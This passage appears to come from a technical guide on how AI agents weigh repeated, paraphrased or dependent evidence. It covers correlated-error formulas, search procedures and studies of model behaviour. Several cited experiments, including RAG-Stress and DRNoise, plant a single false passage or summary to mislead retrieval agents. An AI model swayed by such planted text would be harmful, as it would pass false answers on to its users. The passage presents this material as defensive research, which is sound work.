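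| Documents given to the model | Correct answers, across four models |
|---|---|
| One document | 53–73% |
| Five exact copies | 53–72% |
| Five paraphrases of one document | 57–72% |
| Five documents from different genres | 77–88% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference, while documents from different genres helped every model. In one model, the improvement remained when the researchers used only documents that did not contain the answer's exact wording. They attribute the improvement to the diversity of genres, but a set of five genres may have helped mainly by giving the model one document that was easy to understand. Every set included an encyclopaedia entry, and a single encyclopaedia entry produced 70–85% correct answers, compared with 37–62% for a single social media document. The experiment does not show that the models recognised independent confirmation.

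In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) found that repetition affected models' answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. The study's dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 questions and about 15,000 web documents that argue for one side or the other. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers. Distinct documents changed 63–68% of the answers, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70–77%.

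In a comparison using the largest model, distinct documents were more persuasive than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Repetition had less effect when the model began with one document on each side, though paraphrases remained more persuasive in some smaller models. Many of these questions have no settled answer, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The documents lacked dates and source names, which a model could have used to judge whether they were related.

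The three experiments gave repetition different ways to do harm:

| | Ross and colleagues | Naphade | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model got the documents | Researchers supplied them | Researchers supplied them | The agent searched |
| What the repeated text supported | The correct answer | The side opposing the model's first answer | A false answer, in the harmful case |
| Could copies push out better evidence? | No | No | Yes |
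| Effect of repetition | Little | More changed answers | Less evidence found and more false answers |

In the tests by Ross and colleagues, the model already had a document that supported the correct answer and none that contradicted it, so copies could change little. True echoes helped the agents in EchoSpec because they often failed to find the answer, and the echoes put it at the top of the results. Naphade's models were given every document, so their response to paraphrases was a failure to weigh the evidence rather than to find it. An agent may therefore need protection against both kinds of failure.

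### One false page can be enough

Most of the agents in EchoSpec were small, and larger models may resist false text better. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage to support a wrong answer and gave the passage to 15 systems, without letting them search. They counted only questions that a system had answered correctly with no documents. When the instructions let the systems rely on their own knowledge, the edit misled commercial models on one set of trivia questions 8–13% of the time on average, compared with 36–40% for agents trained to search. Telling the systems to treat the documents as the main source of truth raised these rates to 20–25% and 44–52%.

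An agent usually searches for things it does not already know, and in those searches a model's larger size protects it less against false documents. *DRNoise* (2026) tested larger models on 100 invented business questions, such as which supplier had a current safety certificate and had delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent had to work out the answer from certificates and delivery records. Adding one false summary to the collection reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 82% to 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96% to 26%.

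GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record in every case, but it searched less when the false summary was present, and it found a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. This supports the view that incomplete searching causes most of the harm. However, in two searches the researchers examined closely, the agent retrieved records that refuted the summary but still repeated the false answer.

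These results also show that a single page stating a false answer directly can be enough to end a search if the real evidence takes several steps to put together.

### A search procedure

An agent can apply these findings in four steps:

1. Identify a document or measurement that could settle the claim.
2. Search for that evidence in terms other than the claim's own wording.
3. Prefer a check that observes the fact by a different method from the existing reports.
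4. If the search finds only echoes, leave the question open.

Evidence that could settle the database claim includes the release note, the library's code and a connection test. If the agent identifies these before searching, it has a reason to keep looking when it finds a blog post that answers the question directly. In *DRNoise*, a general instruction to verify evidence reduced GPT-5.4's deference to the false summary from 84% to 69%. Telling the model to distinguish summaries from the underlying records reduced deference to about 20%, although the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the attack would be.

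The agent should then search for the library's name with "release notes" and the version number, or look in the code for the part that connects to the database. Either approach can lead to the evidence, regardless of whether the claim is true, but a search for "dropped support" mostly finds people who believe the claim. The agent should also exclude pages it has already read.

What an agent reads early can influence the rest of its search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supporting document can lead an agent to make similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds evidence against the claim. The researchers gave agents the same medical studies in different orders and scored the evidence the agents read from −1 to 1, according to which side it supported. Putting supporting studies first instead of opposing ones changed the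 average score by about 0.24. Their statistical correction reduced this difference, but it requires a fixed list of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to open each one. An agent searching the web rarely has either, so it is simpler to search for evidence on both sides from the start.

Asking another language model is usually a poor third step, because it may have learned from the same pages and may make the same mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models more readily accept the kinds of errors they tend to make themselves. Reading the library's code or running it is a better check.

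The agent can run the test by installing the old and new versions in separate temporary environments and connecting each to the same database with the same settings and a current driver. If only the new version fails, the setup is probably not to blame. If neither connects, the setup has a problem and the test provides almost no evidence about the claim.

The test is more useful than another search for blog posts. After reading the forum post, the agent's probability that support is gone is 0.70. Suppose the test gives the right answer 95% of the time. The new version then has a 68% chance of failing to connect, which would raise the probability to about 0.98, and a 32% chance of connecting, which would lower it to about 0.11. Reading another copy of the forum post would leave the probability at 0.70.

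The agent should also check that the test and the claim concern the same thing. Maintainers sometimes stop supporting a feature, meaning they no longer test or repair it, before they remove its code. The new version might then still connect even though the release note is correct that support has ended. In that case, the agent has learned both that the connection works now and that the maintainers no longer promise it will.

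Sometimes the agent cannot run a test, perhaps because it has no access to the database. If it also finds no release note and no relevant code, it should tell the user that the agent could not check the claim, which comes from one forum post. It should list where it looked so a later session can try somewhere else.

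## How much weight to give reports that share an origin

An agent that has traced its reports may find several that share an origin but are not copies. Suppose the library's maintainers measure how long a typical query takes in the new version and publish the result as a chart with no numbers. Eight bloggers each estimate the time from the chart. The agent shouldn't count these estimates as eight measurements, because there was only one test. But together they give the plotted time more accurately than one would, so counting them as a single report would waste information. The right weight depends on how much of each blogger's error came from the test and how much came from reading the chart.

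### Shared errors and separate errors

Bara models this situation with two kinds of error. The test has an error that affects every blogger's figure equally, and each blogger adds a separate reading error. Let σ² be the variance (the average squared size) of the test's error, and ν² the variance of a reading error.

1. One blogger's figure has an error variance of σ² + ν².
2. In an average of *m* figures, the reading errors partly cancel but the test's error does not, so the variance is σ² + ν²/*m*.
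3. If each figure had come from a separate test, the variance of the average would be (σ² + ν²)/*m*.
4. The effective number of reports is the number of figures from separate tests that would be as precise as the *m* figures from one test. It equals (σ² + ν²) ÷ (σ² + ν²/*m*).

Let ρ be σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of the variance that comes from the test. This is also the correlation between any two bloggers' errors. The result then simplifies to

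effective number = *m* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose the test and the readings each have a typical error of 10 milliseconds, so both variances are 100 and ρ is 0.5. One figure has a variance of 200, and the average of eight has a variance of 100 + 100/8, or 112.5. The eight figures are therefore worth 200/112.5, or about 1.78, independent ones. Even with unlimited bloggers, the variance could not fall below the test's 100, so their figures could never be worth more than two independent ones (in general, 1/ρ).

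| Reports from one origin | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 4.71 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 7.80 | 3.11 | 1.94 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such ceilings "remarkably low" and found that the value of each additional source can fall quickly. With ρ at 0.5, the second blogger adds a third of a report and the eighth adds less than 0.03 of one. A figure from a separate, equally precise test would add a whole report. If the maintainers also published the number behind the chart, the agent could reach the ceiling just by reading it.

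The formula is exact only if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), all have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation. Suppose an agent has five equally precise estimates, like the five reports about the database: an original, three copies of it, and one independent estimate. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0, for an average of 0.6. With this average, the formula gives 1.47 independent reports, although the agent has two. The result is too low because the formula applies to an average that weights all five estimates equally, which gives the copied estimate 80% of the total weight. The agent should instead apply the formula within each origin and add up the results, provided that the origins' errors are independent.

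### What happened with real model readings

Bara tested these ideas with memos about fictional companies' revenue, using more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each memo stated one division's revenue directly, gave the second's as a percentage of the first's, and gave the third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to add the three together. The memos deviated from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so each answer could contain both a memo error and a reading error.

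Bara first used 100 companies to measure the size of each error, then tested different ways of combining answers on 300 others. Each method produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Intervals that treated 32 readings of one memo as independent contained the true revenue only 26% of the time and understated the typical error by a factor of about 5.5.

To check that the shared memo was responsible, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and changed the number of memos:

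| Source of the 16 reports | Interval contains the truth, treating reports as independent | Interval contains the truth, accounting for shared memos |
|---|---|---|
| One memo | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| Sixteen separate memos | 92.7% | 92.7% |

With a separate memo for each report, the overconfidence disappeared. The number of reports was therefore harmless in itself.

Even after accounting for shared memos, the intervals were too narrow when all 16 reports came from one memo. The method assumed that the model's errors were independent each time it read a memo, but the model often repeated the same error. Averaging 32 readings should have reduced the error variance by about 65%, but reduced it by only 18%. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors on the same memo at 0.72.

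If γ is the correlation between reading errors, the share of variance common to all readings becomes

ρ = (σ² + γν²) ÷ (σ² + ν²)

In Bara's data, this raises ρ from 0.33 to 0.81. 32 readings are then worth 1.22 independent reports by the formula for the effective number, compared with 2.85 if the reading errors were separate. Intervals based on the higher correlation contained the true value 94–95% of the time for every number of readings from 1 to 32.

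Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler method fail, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But the estimate of 0.72 came from the first 100 companies, and the correction worked on the other 300. The experiment used one small model and one kind of arithmetic, and large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Another model or task could have a very different correlation. An agent that rereads the release note five times should still expect to repeat some of its mistakes.

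### Errors shared between models

An agent could try to avoid repeating its own mistakes by asking different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps by looking at questions that two models both got wrong, because shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers.

| Question set | Models | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
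|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for both factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

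In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

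Votes are not normally distributed estimates, so 2.18 is an approximation. Kohli also compared the models' actual accuracy with what independent voting would produce. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. Some questions are harder for everyone, but difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human readers, explained only about 7% of the gap between actual and independent voting.

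*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test with a clearer standard of correctness. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

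More capable models do not necessarily make better panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two responses. Six frontier models were right 89% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the panel was equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with one another. The error correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07, so mixing the two groups added independent evidence. Mixing them did not always improve the majority vote, because a judge that makes different errors may also make more errors.

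Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't think alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If two forecasters independently give an unlikely event a probability of 10% and it happens, both are off by 90 points. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the events themselves, so an agent shouldn't put these figures straight into the effective-number formula.

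Whether errors look independent can depend on how researchers measure them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around its own average. But the averages were often wrong in the same direction across models, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values. Averaging a model's repeated answers can remove the scatter, but not the error in its average, including the part that other models share.

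### A model for yes-or-no claims

Whether the library has dropped support is a yes-or-no question, so the formula for numerical estimates doesn't fit it exactly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the correct probabilities for a simple yes-or-no model.

Suppose a maintainer answers a question about the database at a conference, and three people in the audience post what they heard. The maintainer is speaking from memory and is right with probability *a*. Each listener separately mishears the answer with probability *e* and then posts the opposite. A post is right if the maintainer was right and the listener heard correctly, or if the maintainer was wrong and the listener misheard. The reliability of one post is therefore

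*r* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Shao and colleagues fixed *r* at 65% and varied the dependence δ, the correlation between two posts' errors. When δ is 0, the maintainer is always right, so every mistake comes from a listener. When δ is 1, the listeners always hear correctly, so all three posts repeat what the maintainer said.

The table shows what three agreeing posts are worth. The probabilities assume that the agent started from even odds.

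| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer is right (*a*) | 100% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 65% |
| Listener mishears (*e*) | 35% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Value added by the second post | 1 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Value added by the third post | 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Three posts, in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.865 | 0.742 | 0.688 | 0.650 |

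To convert the number of independent reports into a probability, the agent raises one report's likelihood ratio to that power. At 65% reliability, the ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. With a dependence of 0.3, the number of independent reports is 1.70, so the odds are 1.86 to the power of 1.70, or about 2.87, which is a probability of 0.742.

From even odds, more posts can never raise the agent's belief above the maintainer's own reliability. The posts provide information about the database only through what the maintainer said. If *q* is the agent's probability that the maintainer said support is gone, the probability that support is actually gone is

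*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

Because the maintainer is right more often than wrong, the agent's belief is highest when *q* is 1, where it equals *a*. With a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing posts already make the agent 98.5% sure of what the maintainer said, which gives a belief of 0.742. The ceiling is 0.749, so a thousand more posts could add less than one percentage point.

The ceiling is different if the agent has other evidence. If that evidence had put the probability that support was gone at 25%, the prior odds would be 1/3. Learning exactly what the maintainer said would multiply those odds by 0.749/0.251, or 2.98, and raise the probability to about 50%, and further posts could not raise it beyond that.

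If the posts split two to one, they count as exactly one report for the majority side at any dependence below 1, because one post on each side cancels out. Dependence therefore matters only when the reports from one origin agree.

The formula for numerical estimates would give too much weight here. It counts three reports with a dependence of 0.3 as 1.875 independent reports, which gives a probability of 0.761, already above the maintainer's reliability of 0.749. As the number of posts grows without limit, the count approaches 3.33 and the probability approaches 0.887. An agent can use the formula as a rough guide for yes-or-no claims, but it should never let reports from one origin raise the odds by more than the origin itself would.

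### What simple rules cost

An agent can calculate the exact probability only if it knows the dependence. Shao and colleagues compared simpler rules in a setting with two independent origins, each with three reports. The prior probability was 25%, 50% or 75%. They calculated how far each rule's answer would be from the exact probability on average:

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
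| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count the earliest report from each origin | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each origin's majority as one report | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Discount each report by overlap | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |
| Drop reports with identical wording | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |

These are average squared errors. An error of 0.01 corresponds to being off by about 10 percentage points, and 0.04 to about 20 points.

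Counting every report is exact when the reports are independent and gets worse as dependence rises. Counting only the earliest report from each origin gets better as dependence rises, because it protects the agent completely against copies but discards useful reports when there are no copies. Counting every report is still better at a dependence of 0.3, but counting only the earliest is better at 0.6.

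Taking the majority of each origin's reports is better than taking the earliest report whenever dependence is below 1. Both rules count three agreeing reports as one. But if the reports split two to one, the earliest will disagree with the other two a third of the time, and the agent will then count the origin on the wrong side. The majority rule gives a split origin exactly the right weight, so its only error is giving too little weight to reports that agree.

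The overlap rule reduces the weight of a report according to how many other reports share its origin. Here each report counts for one fifth, so three agreeing reports count for 0.6 of a report. Even if two of them are exact copies, the three together should count for one report, which is why the rule still has an error at a dependence of 1. A discount needs a lower limit so that adding copies never makes an origin count for less than a single report from it would.

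The accuracy of a rule that drops identically worded reports depends on how the reports happen to be phrased. In half of the cases, every report used the same sentence pattern, so the rule discarded independent reports, and its error at a dependence of 0 was 0.0685. In the other half, every report was worded differently, so the rule removed nothing, and its error at a dependence of 0 was zero.

The majority rule is the safest of these five if the agent knows which reports share an origin but not how dependent they are. Its largest error in the table is 0.0188, compared with 0.0296 for counting everything and 0.0447 for counting the earliest report. This ranking applies to three reports per origin at 65% reliability. If an origin had 30 reports with separate errors, counting their majority as a single 65% report would discard much more information. The figures also assume that a program applies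 each rule exactly, and a language model told to count each origin once may not do so.

### Estimating how many sources a memory contains

All of these rules depend on identifying which reports share an origin. An agent can do this by following links, comparing shared mistakes, or using a trained model to estimate the grouping. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a trained model this way for groups of agents that write to a shared memory.

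The system, CAMA, retrieves ten memories for each question and sorts them into up to six hidden sources. It can split a memory between two sources, because the memory may combine information from both. CAMA is more likely to group memories when their recorded provenance is related, but it doesn't have to, since two notes from the same document may answer different parts of a question.

CAMA then measures how clearly each source is present, using only the memory that fits it best. Adding more copies therefore doesn't make a source more prominent. If *p* is each source's share of the total presence, the effective number of sources is

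1 ÷ (sum of all *p*²)

Suppose the forum post and its three copies belong entirely to one source and the release note to another. Each source has a share of 1/2, so the effective number of sources is 2. If the second source were only half as clearly present as the first, the shares would be 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective number would be 1.8.

CAMA averages the support within each source, gives more weight to sources it rates as reliable, and compares the possible answers. If there are too few sources or the result is still uncertain, it can search the memory again with different wording or trace a memory back to its parent, up to three times in total.

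Lin and colleagues tested CAMA on three sets of questions about long-term memory, after adding paraphrases and summaries of existing memories. The table shows results from one set, MemoryAgentBench:

| Method | Correct answers overall | Correct when copies outnumbered the right evidence | Sensitivity to added copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over memories | 51.8% | 33.5% | 44.8 |
| Best existing method tested | 63.4% | 60.7% | 15.3 |
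| CAMA without sorting into sources | 58.4% | 48.2% | 32.7 |
| CAMA without provenance | 64.4% | 63.4% | 13.8 |
| CAMA | 67.3% | 71.2% | 7.8 |

Sorting memories into sources accounted for much of the improvement. Provenance helped further, but CAMA did fairly well without it. This is consistent with Bara's proof that text alone cannot always reveal copying, because CAMA had learned from examples what copies in these tests tend to look like. The researchers made the copies by methods such as paraphrasing and summarising, and copies from real agents or websites may be harder to recognise.

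CAMA's effective number also differs from the one in Bara's formula in that it measures how evenly the memories cover different sources, not how often those sources make the same mistake. Two developers who used the same faulty driver could count as two sources, even though their reports together would be worth only one.

### When the dependence is unknown

Engineers face a similar problem when they combine estimates from several sensors or robots that may have exchanged data earlier. In 1997, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a cautious solution called covariance intersection, which combines numerical estimates without assuming anything about how their errors are related.

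Suppose two estimates have variances *P*₁ and *P*₂. If they were independent, the agent would add their precisions, 1/*P*₁ and 1/*P*₂, to get the precision of the combined estimate. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the precisions:

1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that engineers usually choose it to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. The combined estimate is an average of the two original estimates, weighted by each one's share of the combined precision.

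*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of combining two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Assuming independence would reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of *c*, their simple average has a variance of (1 + *c*)/2. This is 0.5 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical, so a stated variance of 1 is never too small for the average.

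For two estimates of a single number, covariance intersection keeps the more precise one. It is more useful when each estimate covers several quantities. Suppose one benchmark estimates a query's running time with a variance of 1 and its memory use with a variance of 4, while another benchmark has these variances reversed. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 for both quantities. The agent then has a reasonably good estimate of each, whereas either benchmark alone would give it a poor estimate of one. Treating the benchmarks as independent would give variances of 0.8, which could be far too low.

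The guarantee holds only if the original estimates do not understate their errors, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) makes clear. If both benchmarks' stated errors are too small, combining the benchmarks cautiously will not correct that. *State Estimation* (2026) also describes the method's results as pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as completely correlated and cannot benefit from any independent information they contain. Bara therefore recommends such methods for reports whose dependence is unknown, and a model of the dependence where the agent has one.

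For a yes-or-no claim, an agent can calculate how much the unknown dependence matters. Suppose two reports support the same claim, each is right with probability *r*, and the dependence between them is δ. From even odds, the probability that the claim is true is

[*r*² + δ*r*(1 − *r*)] ÷ [*r*² + (1 − *r*)² + 2δ*r*(1 − *r*)]

The numerator is the probability that both reports are right, and the denominator adds the probability that both are wrong. If the forum post and the release note are each right 70% of the time, the results are:

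| Dependence | Probability that support is gone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.845 |
| 0.2 | 0.801 |
| 0.5 | 0.753 |
| 1 | 0.700 |

An agent that stores claims only above 0.80 can accept this one if the dependence is no more than about 0.2. If its threshold were 0.65 or 0.90, the dependence would not change the decision, and the agent could stop investigating it. At 0.80, it should find out whether the forum poster had already read the release note when they blamed the library for the connection error.

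## Testing how language models count repeated evidence

In most agents, a language model reads the reports and decides how confident to be. Its answer may not show whether it counted a copy as confirmation or ignored an independent second source. People are a useful comparison because, in experiments, they often count repeated evidence more than once.

### How people count repeated evidence

In 2019 Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil reported four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Participants read several news articles that agreed on a prediction, for instance about Japan's economy, and one that disagreed. The agreeing articles each cited a different primary source for some participants and all cited the same one for others. Both groups were about equally confident in the majority's conclusion, even when participants had just stated that several independent sources are more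 believable than one.

The participants may have had a reason for this. Economists who study the same country often use the same data, so four named sources may not be independent. In 2022 Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes found that the illusion occurred when it was unclear whether the sources were independent. When the researchers made it obvious that each source had its own data, participants generally found several sources more convincing than one source repeated.

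Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, also from 2019, removed this ambiguity by using numbers. Participants estimated an unknown quantity and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each estimated the quantity independently. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others.

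Both groups had the same information, because anyone can work out the original estimates from the averages. Suppose the first computer gives 100 and the other three give 20 each. The average of the four estimates is 40. The second group would see 100, 60, 60 and 60. A participant who averaged those numbers would get 70, because all four include the first estimate.

Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for it fully. Most could do the arithmetic, and their answers improved greatly when the experimenters drew their attention to the original estimates. The main difficulty was noticing that something needed correcting. Shao and colleagues cite both 2019 studies as part of the motivation for telling a model to count each source once, a common remedy in AI systems.

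### When the model has all the figures

Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Each model answered 2,976 problems like those the researchers had used to compare the simpler rules. Each problem had three reports from each of two origins. The prompt included the prior, the reliability (65%), the dependence and which reports shared an origin, so the models could calculate the exact probability.

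Opus came within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but two problems, and Sol on all but one. Both used some reasoning before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off, so the results don't compare the models at their best.

The table shows how much weight the models gave to three agreeing reports from one origin, measured in independent reports. The researchers estimated these weights by fitting a formula to the models' answers. The last two rows show open-weight models that answered a slightly different prompt.

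| | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.06 | 2.99 | 2.87 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.54 | 3.23 | 3.19 | 5.51 |

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Even when the three reports were certain to be the same (a dependence of 1), it counted them as nearly three independent reports. Luna gave the reports too little weight. In more than half of the problems, it returned the prior probability stated in the prompt.

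The researchers then added the instruction to use only the earliest report from each origin, count it once and ignore the others. The next table shows how much this reduced each model's average squared error. A negative number means the answers got worse.

| | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
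| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.005 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction to count each origin once in every problem, so their answers had the same errors as the rule. For example, if all six reports agree, the prior is 0.5, and the reports' errors are independent, the correct probability is 0.976, but the rule gives 0.775. The instruction lowered both models' accuracy except when reports from the same origin were certain to match. Haiku lost accuracy at low dependence for the same reason, but gained accuracy at high dependence, where its answers without the instruction had been further from the correct probability than the rule's.

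Luna hardly followed the instruction, giving the rule's answer in only four of the 1,639 problems where that answer differed from the prior. Its accuracy still improved when dependence was 0, apparently because the instruction moved its answers away from the prior. Its gains at the other levels were too small to distinguish from zero. The instruction harmed Opus and Sol most, but a developer who checked only whether the models obeyed would conclude that it worked best on those two.

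A milder note told the models that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one origin may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It never raised the average squared error of the four commercial models by more than 0.0002. But at full dependence it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, a tenth as much as the count-once instruction did.

Real agents almost never know the dependence as a number. In a later exploratory test on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues withheld the number and the error rates behind it, and described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. They still told the models the prior, the reliability of each report and which reports shared an origin.

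Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of these problems and Sol in 435, although both had matched it in all 998 when they had the figures. Without the figures they could not calculate the exact answer, so a miss was not necessarily a reasoning error. Both models still adjusted sensibly. Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 when dependence was moderate and 1.36 when it was high, close to the exact 1.70 and 1.27. Haiku's count barely changed, from 2.28 to 2.20. The test did not include the count-once instruction, so it does not show whether the instruction would help a strong model that has to guess the dependence.

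### Recognising a shared origin without using it

In those problems, the prompt labelled the origin of every report and explained why it mattered. Ordinary documents are less explicit. Medical researchers, for example, often publish a main report on a clinical trial, followed by papers on particular groups of patients or longer follow-ups. The later papers may contain new findings, but they are based on the same trial.

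Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models take into account that two reports can come from the same study. One case was the claim that the drug erenumab reduces how often people get migraines. The model first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It could then receive either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

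The researchers used two tasks to ask about these papers, each in a fresh session. In the recognition task, they gave the model both papers and asked it to pick the one from an independent study. In the aggregation task, they gave it only one of the two and asked it to assess the evidence for the claim, including whether the added paper independently corroborated it.

GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in 10 out of 10 attempts in each of three medical cases. But in 5 out of 5 attempts per case, it also labelled the later paper from the original trial as independent corroboration. It treated exact repeats as adding nothing, so it made this mistake only when a new text reported an old study.

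Three cases are a small sample, and the repeated attempts show only that the model was consistent. The recognition task was also easier in one respect, because the model was told to look for an independent study. The result is still strong evidence that a model can identify a shared origin without using that knowledge when it weighs the evidence.

In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues gave the models trial identifiers and told them to combine evidence by trial. In both cases, GPT-5.5 went from making the mistake in 4 out of 5 attempts to never making it, and it continued to credit the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the mistake every time. Unlike the count-once instruction, this one did not tell the models to ignore any of the papers, so they could still use the papers' details in a later analysis.

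Models also differ in how much the independence of evidence affects their choices. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and changed one feature at a time. Making the evidence independent changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol followed whichever source had the better record, which may explain why independence had so little effect.

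That study found the same gap between recognizing a source's track record and using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable of two sources 99.5% of the time, but swapping their records did not change its choices at all. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable source every time and switched sides every time the records were swapped.

### When wording and labels stand in for independence

If a model does not work out where reports came from, something else must determine how much they change its beliefs. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) investigated this with short news reports about invented people, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. The experiments varied the number of reports, the wording and the outlets, and sometimes added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often four older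 models accepted a false claim.

| What the model read | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
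| Three identical reports from three outlets, with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Llama responded to the number of outlets. It was no more likely to accept a claim after three copies from one outlet than after a single report, but it usually accepted the claim when three outlets printed the same text. Gemini Pro responded to wording. It accepted every false claim that appeared in three differently worded versions, although nothing showed that anyone had gathered the information separately. Flash usually accepted a claim after one report.

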